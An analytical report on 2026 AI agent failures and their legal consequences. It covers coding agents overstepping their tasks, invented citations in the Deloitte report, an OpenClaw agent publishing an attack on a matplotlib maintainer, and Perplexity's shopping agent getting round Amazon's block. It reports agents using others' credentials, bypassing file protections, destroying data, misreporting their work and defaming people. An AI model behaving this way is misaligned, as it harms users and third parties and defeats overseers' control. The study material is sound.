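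### How often coding agents exceed their task

Developers now describe this behaviour in their own models fairly openly. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took unwanted initiative, including attempts to alter the structure of a live database. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. Moonshot described "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3 and suggested that training on long tasks might cause it. These reports show that the problem affects models from more than one company, but they do not state how often it occurs.

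Ordinary coding tests do not give one either. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark built on 10,000 runs, notes that task-completion tests count a run as a success even if the agent did something unauthorised along the way. An agent that fixed PocketOS's test environment but also deleted an unrelated volume could have passed such a test.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark of harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder, where an agent can complete the task but still do damage by taking steps the user never approved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, summarises the results from 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code and two similar tools, which let the agent work with few interruptions, overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The wording of the task mattered even more.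 Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0 per cent of runs when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1 per cent when it did not.

Stating the limits of every task takes a deployer almost no effort and seems to help. But a test that states these limits will make an agent look safer than it is with real users, who seldom state them.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides the closest measurement of what happened at PocketOS. To keep the models from recognising a test, the researchers took 100 real coding sessions from public projects, cut each one partway through and had another model continue it in the user's style. They then steered the session towards one of three temptations. In one, the agent's own credential was rejected while a colleague's valid credential lay in a nearby file. They ran 900 trials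 across three models. No model said outright that it was being tested, and a model voiced a suspicion in only five trials.

Depending on the model, agents used the colleague's credential in one to six of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. At these rates, a company whose agents met this situation 1,000 times a year could expect between 10 and 60 such uses. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.6, so the figures are not direct evidence about the agent at PocketOS. Average overreach across all the trials was low, at 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score, but an average this low can still include a session in which an agent destroys a database.

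The other two temptations were a file protected against editing and a user who asked questions without requesting any change. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the file protection most often, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question as an order. When the researchers added a written rule against bypassing the protection, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in some sessions. A written prohibition may therefore work for only some models, so a deployer has to test the one it uses.

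It also has to test again after an upgrade. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or take more access than it needed. Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was supposed to be better at working without human help. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that, according to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in separate evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

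## Research agents that guess: the Deloitte report

PocketOS's customers discovered the missing database the next morning. An invented reference in a research report can go unnoticed for much longer, because the report looks finished and few readers look up the footnotes. In 2025 the Australian arm of Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, delivered a government report that misquoted a court and cited books and articles that did not exist. Deloitte's staff had used AI for parts of the work and put the results into the report themselves, so the case does not prove what a fully autonomous research agent would do.

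### What Deloitte delivered

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework consists of the rules and software that DEWR uses to penalise unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and Region quotes DEWR as saying that the department published it on 14 August.

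Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of examples, which appears in emails DEWR (2025) later released. Two of the cited books were attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. The report cited one of them on five different pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney about welfare conditions, which Deloitte had used to support a point about modular software design.

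A second list followed five days later. It concerned *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 case about the "robodebt" scheme, in which the government had calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes. The report quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The judge's name was Davies, and the order had no such paragraphs. One of the invented sentences said that the state could not lawfully reduce a person's entitlements on an "assumption unsupported by evidence".

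Most of the references were correct, which made the false ones harder to spot. When DEWR staff later checked Deloitte's footnotes one by one, they marked 13 of the first 45 entries for review. They could not find four of the works, and several other entries had ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date or wrong first names. DEWR had missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in eleven footnotes, but did not ask whether the cited works existed.

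### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could analyse software code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete draft citations in the required style, using a source list they supplied. Staff reviewed the output but missed some of the errors.

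The request to complete the citations may explain the invented books. Citations have a predictable form, so a model can easily fill a gap with a plausible title and publisher. Deloitte has not published the prompts, but a model asked to complete a list is unlikely to leave an entry blank.

Deloitte also said in its letter that it had told DEWR what caused the errors. DEWR replied that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never mentioned AI. DEWR demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment was for a report of professional quality and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte returned the money. The refund was about 22 per cent of the fee.

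DEWR published a corrected report on 3 October. Its methodology section now disclosed the AI code-analysis tool that DEWR had approved, licensed and hosted. RealKM (2025) quotes Rudge as calling this disclosure a "confession", but Deloitte's covering letter, which lists the changes, does not mention any new disclosure of MyAssist or of the use of ChatGPT for citations. Readers could therefore learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not which use had caused the errors.

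Rudge also noticed that the new version replaced single invented references with five or more real ones. According to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, he took this to mean that the original claims were not based on any particular source. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Both claims could be true, since a recommendation can be sensible even if the search for supporting literature came afterwards.

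The damage to Deloitte's reputation lasted longer than the dispute over the fee. Its chief executive apologised in October, and in a letter to DEWR, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By December the partner responsible was leaving, and the Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). In February 2026 DEWR corrected the report again, which suggests that Deloitte's review had missed errors. Fortune reports that a Canadian news site had meanwhile found apparently similar errors in a 526-page health report that cost the province of Newfoundland and Labrador nearly C$1.6 million.

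Other large firms had similar trouble in 2026. EY Canada withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty schemes after GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, said that 16 of the report's 27 sources were invented, were misattributed or led to broken pages (Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*). EY said the report was not client work, so no client could ask for a refund. GPTZero also found invented citations in four PwC Middle East reports, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). None of these accounts establishes that an autonomous agent did the research.

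### Invented citations in court

Courts are more likely to catch such errors because the opposing lawyers and the judge have good reason to look up every cited case. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, though recent figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

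*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. Judges usually let them off with a warning, but lawyers are more likely to have to pay. In the decisions from April and May 2026 that Charlotin lists, American courts ordered lawyers to pay between $1,000 and $17,200, and sometimes struck out their briefs or referred the lawyers to their professional body. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

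The largest penalties are much higher. In December 2025 a federal judge in Oregon imposed $110,000 in fines and legal fees on two lawyers, ABA Journal reports. The judge also permanently dismissed their clients' claims, partly because evidence suggested that one client had taken part (NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*, 2026). The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two other lawyers a total of $30,000 and said smaller fines had not worked, according to ComplexDiscovery.

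Buying a specialist tool does not remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

### Why models guess

Scoring that gives no points for "I don't know" rewards guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. The table shows its expected score.

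| Scoring | Declines the 30 questions | Guesses on all 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right, 0 otherwise | 70 | 70 + 3 = 73 |
| 1 point if right, minus 1 if wrong, 0 for declining | 70 | 70 + 3 − 27 = 46 |

A developer that selects models by the first score will choose the one that guesses, even though 27 of its answers are false. If it used the second score, it would choose the model that declines to answer.

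*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests on popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Some tests also use a language model to grade answers, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings can also encourage guessing, because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. These arguments concern incentives and do not measure how much of a given model's guessing comes from its training.

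### Guess rates in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions, to measure how often models guess, which it calls the "hallucination rate". In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest. In late October it was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

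To see what these rates mean for a research report, suppose that each model faces 1,000 questions and cannot answer 300 of them correctly.

| Model | Guess rate | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Share of all answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 177 | 123 | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 150 | 150 | 17.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 33 | 267 | 4.5% |
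| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 12 | 288 | 1.7% |

The last column matters most to a client, who sees only the answers the model gave. At a guess rate of 59 per cent, one in five of those answers would be false, compared with about one in 60 at a rate of 4 per cent. All four models would still score 70 per cent on a test that counted only correct answers.

Models differ in how many questions they fail, so a guess rate has to be read together with accuracy. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero and be useless. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places it second for accuracy on these questions, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

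Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. In September Artificial Analysis reported that the guessing rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy.

A deployer that chooses a model by its overall rank may get one that guesses often. In Artificial Analysis' main ranking, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the score and avoiding wrong guesses for 5 per cent (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Cutting a model's guess rate from 59 to 4 per cent would therefore add only 2.75 points out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon although its guess rate is more than five times as high.

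The rates also do not directly predict the number of errors in a report. A research agent can search for a fact it does not know, and a firm can require it to attach a source to every claim. But *The Confidence Dichotomy* found that search does not reliably correct overconfidence. An agent that finds nothing must still either leave a gap or fill it with a guess.

### Professional work on the Remote Labor Index

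Companies still have good reason to use these models. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

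A model can therefore match professionals on a fair share of projects and still guess on half the factual questions it cannot answer correctly, as Opus 5.5 does. The two tests measure different things. An evaluator can see whether an animation runs smoothly, but cannot tell an invented footnote from a real one without looking it up.

Even at a success rate of 41.3 per cent, a firm that gave an agent 100 such projects could expect about 41 results of professional standard and 59 that fell short. The firm would have to pay someone to tell them apart, which would reduce its savings. If it skipped that review, its clients would receive the substandard work too.

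### What the signing firm owes its client

Courts judge professional negligence against the care and skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. In common-law countries a client can usually also sue for breach of contract, because a contract for professional services normally includes a promise of reasonable care and skill. The firm owes this care whether a partner, a junior employee or a language model drafted the text.

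Reasonable care depends partly on how easily the firm could have avoided the error. Deloitte's draft had at least 138 footnotes. At five minutes each, a junior employee could have checked that every cited work existed in about 12 hours, which is little work for a contract worth A$440,000. Deloitte would struggle to persuade a court that a competent consultancy could reasonably skip that check, especially because it trained its staff to compare AI output with the original sources. An internal policy like this is evidence that the firm knew what care required, although breaking it is not automatically negligent.

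DEWR would have had more trouble proving a large loss. If the recommendations were sound, as Deloitte says, the loss was mainly the staff time spent checking references and handling the dispute. Recovering the final instalment was simpler because DEWR only had to argue that the report fell below the standard it was paying for. Deloitte also states in its letters that a scheme under Australia's professional standards legislation limits its liability, so even a client with a larger loss might not recover all of it.

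The loss could be much larger in a commercial case. Suppose a consultancy uses a research agent to investigate a factory that a client wants to buy. The agent cannot find out whether the factory has a waste permit, but reports that it does and cites an invented entry in a public register. The client buys the factory, and the regulator closes it for three months because it has no permit. The client could claim the difference between the price it paid and what the factory was worth without a permit, and possibly the cost of the closure. If the agent had written "no permit found", the client could have asked the seller about it or decided not to buy.

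Outsiders who rely on a report have a weaker claim. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the companion to the final report, says it is solely for the Australian government and that Deloitte accepts "no duty of care to any other person or entity". A disclaimer is not always decisive, but Australian courts are already cautious about such claims. In *Esanda Finance v Peat Marwick Hungerfords* (1997), the High Court held that auditors did not owe a lender a duty of care merely because they could foresee that it might rely on their work. An unemployed person who lost benefits because DEWR had followed bad advice would therefore struggle to sue Deloitte, and would normally have to challenge DEWR's decision instead.

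Lawyers have a more explicit duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Supervisors can be responsible too. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb $1,001, mainly for failing to supervise another lawyer at his firm who had filed invented citations (Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026)). Consultancies have no such rule, but a partner who signs an agent's report without checking it is much like a supervisor who never reads a junior's work.

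Software can do part of the checking. A firm could hold a report until a program has found every cited work in a library catalogue or court database. Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project that check legal citations this way. Such a program would have caught the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, but it would miss a real article cited for a claim it does not contain, so a person still has to read the sources behind the claims the client will act on.

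## An agent attacks a named person: the matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh was a third party who had no dealings with the agent's operator. Deloitte's staff had at least reviewed their report before sending it out, but the operator says nobody read this article before the agent published it.

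### A rejected code change

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that its volunteers had received a flood of poor code from AI tools, so they required a person who understood each change to take part in submitting it. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging accounts and lets it work unattended.

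According to Moth, in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected*, the agent proposed a small change on GitHub that it said made one operation 36 per cent faster, and Shambaugh closed the request within 40 minutes. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written it up as practice for beginners, although making the change himself would have been quicker. The maintainers later decided the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so Shambaugh says they would not have accepted the code anyway.

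The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. The article called him insecure and said he had rejected the code to protect "his little fiefdom". A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the first article stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

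Shambaugh sees the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If so, the agent was persistent in an unusual way, because it pressured the person who had rejected its code instead of improving the code. The agent was also overconfident, since it had no evidence of what Shambaugh felt.

### What the operator admitted

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder. Shambaugh published the operator's statement, and the AI Incident Database (2026) keeps a copy. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work and blog often. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reactions,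 the operator told it only to "act more professional".

Some of this account can be checked against public records, but the most important part cannot.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote and posted the article | The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in, too soon for a person to have done the research and writing | Does not show who had the idea |
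| The operator neither ordered nor read it | The operator's word, and the agent's comment that guidance came only afterwards | The operator is anonymous, released no message logs and could have written to the agent at any time |
| The personality file is genuine | The operator's copy matches one on the agent's blog | The operator could post to that blog too, and the agent's copy lacks the last few lines |
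| The operator let the agent run for six more days | The agent's public activity | The operator gave no reason |

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These estimates are his alone, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence for and against the explanation he favours.

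### The personality file

OpenClaw agents read a file called SOUL.md at every step. It works like part of a system prompt, except that the agent can rewrite it. MJ Rathbun's file opened by telling the agent that it was important and a "scientific programming God". Several lines fit what it did:

- "Have strong opinions", followed by an instruction to stop hedging.
- "Don't stand down", followed by "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you."
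- "Be resourceful", which told it to work things out before asking.
- "Champion Free Speech".

The line about not standing down encourages persistence, and the one about hedging encourages overconfidence. An agent that follows both could easily treat a rejection as bullying and state a guess about someone's motives as fact. But the file contained no instruction to investigate people or write about them. It also included the preference "charm over cruelty", and its only firm rule, which was worded more crudely, was not to be nasty or leak private information. The article broke at least the first half of that rule. Theahura, a writer whom Shambaugh quotes, called the file "a very tame configuration".

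The operator's other instructions explain at least as much. An agent with the same personality but no blog could have been rude only in the discussion of its code, where readers would also have seen Shambaugh's reasons. If the operator had told the agent to ask before replying, they would have had a chance to stop it. Measuring how much the file contributed would require running the same agent through the same rejection with and without those lines, which would be difficult here because the operator switched between models from several providers.

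It is also uncertain whether a person wrote the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator did not know when they had entered the file. Some passages in the file contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your" for "You're", while others read like a model's prose. A deployer can avoid this uncertainty by making the file read-only for the agent and keeping every earlier version. Without that record, a company could not show a court whether it had chosen its agent's combative instructions or merely failed to notice them.

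### Tests with real email accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six OpenClaw agents in the same month. Four used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a real email account, access to the chat service Discord and its own virtual machine, with almost no limits on what it could do there. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong but does not estimate how often such failures occur.

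The researchers added a defamation case after the two weeks. A researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, said that a man named "Haman Harasha" was threatening violence, and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Without checking the story, Ash emailed its entire contact list and others, and people began asking about the message within minutes. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it.

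One agent also accused another without a researcher asking it to. Ash had wiped its own email setup at a researcher's request to protect a secret she had told it, and then wrote about this on Moltbook. An agent from outside the laboratory put Ash on a public "arrests" list for stealing the researcher's password, although she had given Ash the password herself.

Ash spread the story about Harasha because someone it took for its owner told it to, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator denies giving any such order. The study is therefore better evidence that agents will pass on an accusation without checking it than that they will start a campaign by themselves. Its agents rarely took the initiative, even when told to act autonomously, and kept asking people for detailed instructions. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to schedule almost everything itself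 and to stop asking, which may explain why it behaved differently.

Shapira and colleagues ask, but do not answer, who would be responsible for such harm: the owner, the person who triggered the act, or the companies that supplied the software and the model. Existing law partly answers this question for defamation.

### Fact, opinion and fault

In the United States, a person suing for defamation generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the statement harmed their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. An opinion qualifies only if it implies false facts.

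Much of the article about Shambaugh would probably count as opinion. Its account of his motives began with "Here's what I think actually happened", and no evidence could settle whether he was insecure. But its claim that he had hidden other bots' comments is either true or false. Shambaugh says the article presented invented details as truth, but to win a case he would have to identify them and show that they damaged him. His case may therefore be weaker than his frequent use of the word "defamatory" suggests.

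The operator, rather than the software, would be the publisher. The agent disputed this in a GitHub comment, wrongly arguing that a boss can dismiss an employee but an operator can do little except add to the system prompt. The operator could have switched the agent off or deleted the article, and the agent did disappear from GitHub after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

Fault is harder to establish when nobody read the text. Shambaugh is probably a private individual, who would normally have to show at least negligence. He could argue that it was careless to let an agent publish articles about real people that nobody had read, especially an agent told to have strong opinions and not to ask. The operator could reply that no agent was known to have done this before, but language models were already notorious for making false statements about people. A public figure would have to prove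 that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, which is nearly impossible if no person had seen the text. But an operator who reads the article after the target complains, learns that it is false and leaves it online can no longer claim ignorance.

### Google's summaries before a Munich court

German law avoids part of this problem because a claimant who only wants the statements stopped does not have to prove fault. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted a publishing house and its subsidiary this kind of injunction against Google. Google's search box had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the publisher's name. Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI summary that began "Yes" and accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The written judgment, LG München I (2026), found that the summary had confused the publishers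 with unrelated companies. The summary's first cited source, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so had to act only once someone reported an obvious violation. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, for three reasons set out in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The summary used its own words and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Finally, if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the owners of those pages had never made the accusations. The court also said that Google could have checked the summary against its sources, though it cannot be expected to check every page in its search results.

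Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to doubt it. A magazine is likewise responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

The court also banned the accusations it treated as opinion, including that of dishonest business practices, because they were based on false facts. It gave less weight to free speech because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they expressed nobody's conviction. On this reasoning, a German court might also ban an agent's remarks about someone's insecurity if they were based on invented details. The court did allow a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because it was not especially damaging and the publishers had not shown it to be false.

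The order carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that it is an interim injunction, so it awards no damages. The ruling was not final when Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal.

### American claims over chatbots

American law is less settled. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reported in late 2025 that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The activist Robby Starbuck had sued Meta over AI-generated claims that he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. The settlement creates no precedent, but it shows that a company may prefer to make concessions before a court rules.

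Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million over output that called him, among other things, a "child rapist". Google answered that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). On 24 July, the judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Delaware Superior Court, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that she left the new legal questions for later. One of them is Starbuck's claim that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. He says he learned this from the chatbot, which is poor evidence for the same reason the PocketOS agent's confession is.

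The decision is weak evidence of who will win. Volokh and Bambauer point out in *Can AI Libel You?* that Delaware's rules make it unusually easy to get past this stage. They also argue that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, does not cover text a company's own AI generates. An agent's operator could not rely on it either, but GitHub probably could, because it only hosted the agent's blog.

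Google's two defences would not help an operator like MJ Rathbun's. Shambaugh did not prompt the agent to write about him, the article was public, and some readers believed it.

### Why the correction arrives late

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly when people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog without reading his account or the GitHub discussion. The agent could accuse him of fearing competition without citing any sources, but to refute the accusation he had to explain the project's policy, the purpose of beginners' tasks and the history of one code change, and readers had to be willing to follow the explanation.

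He was better placed than most people to do this. In another post kept in the AI Incident Database, he explains that he recognised the author as an AI agent, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had hours free that day to write a reply. Even so, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. It admitted this and withdrew the article, but some readers took the withdrawal to mean that the attack itself had not happened. Shambaugh also worries that an employer's AI system may one day find the agent's article and treat it as a fair description of him.

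A business can lose customers over false AI-generated claims before it learns why. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over such claims. Google also suggested searches about a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. Justin Nielsen, one of Wolf River's founders, said that once customers see such a warning, "it's damn near impossible to win them back" (*Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*).

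Deployers are often slow to correct a falsehood because the complaint does not reach anyone who can act on it. The Munich publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied by email the same day that the address could not handle the complaint and directed them to an online form. Eight days later, the search still produced much the same accusations. Google eventually changed the summary, but the court granted the order because nothing guaranteed that the false claims would not return.

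MJ Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous and avoid most of the consequences, but a company whose agent published such an article under its brand could not. The company would have to explain itself after people had already reacted, as Cursor did after its support bot invented a login policy. Shambaugh wants rules that make every agent traceable to its operator, which would help targets get a falsehood removed but would not stop it from being published.

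Requiring approval for any post that names a person would have stopped this one. Keeping the blog private would have been simpler and also enough. The operator wanted a convenient way to see what the agent was doing, and a private blog would have provided that just as well.

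## Agents on other companies' websites: Amazon v. Perplexity

A retailer may not know whether a customer or an AI agent is clicking through its store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for users without identifying itself. Perplexity is the vendor, the shopper who gives the assistant its task is the deployer, and Amazon is a third party. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the case led to the first federal appeals decision on how US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

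### How the assistant shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer, like most browsers. Suppose a user who is signed in to Amazon asks the assistant for a desk lamp under $40. The browser loads a page from Amazon, and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click on the third lamp. The assistant clicks, the browser requests the next page, and the cycle repeats until the lamp is in the basket. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's browser, but the assistant needs a task from the user and instructions from Perplexity. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* quotes the court's opinion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

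Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Browsers send websites a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Without such a label, a website that wants to exclude an agent has to guess which visits come from one, and may turn away real customers by mistake.

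Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant put customers' accounts at risk and might not pick the best product or price. Amazon also had a commercial reason to object, because customers don't see its adverts when an agent goes straight to a product. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to stop users from avoiding "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" them with.

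The complaint alleges that Perplexity knew Amazon objected. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes a technical barrier that Amazon put up on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got round it. Amazon then contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September.

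### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and under a similar Californian law. The CFAA, passed in 1986, makes unauthorised access to computers a crime and lets victims sue.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the whole case. She called it a close question but thought Amazon was likely to win, because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if customers had. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there.

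Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and the court put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed briefs supporting Perplexity, as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban (Riley's *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026)).

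### Why the user is the one who accesses Amazon

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what Amazon had to show: that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges thought Amazon would probably fail on access. Their reasoning has five steps:

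1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person, which in law includes a company.
2. Accessing a computer means entering the system itself.
3. The assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", however advanced it is, so it cannot break this law.
4. Perplexity is a legal person, but its servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
5. The user's browser does communicate with Amazon's servers, and the assistant helps the user carry out a task there. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon.

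Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also regards agents as tools, but that alone does not decide the case, because it leaves open who is using the tool. The user set the goal, but Perplexity's servers determined each click. The judges replied that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers. Similarly, a friend who looks over your shoulder and tells you which button to press has not logged in to your account. The comparison is imperfect because you could refuse to press the button, whereas Comet's user may not be watching the screen.

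The court also had to address its 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook through its own systems, and the court held it liable under the CFAA even though Facebook users had agreed to let it in. In the later case *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension only collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and that court did not treat this as access. Comet's assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, but the judges considered the lack of direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's decisive.

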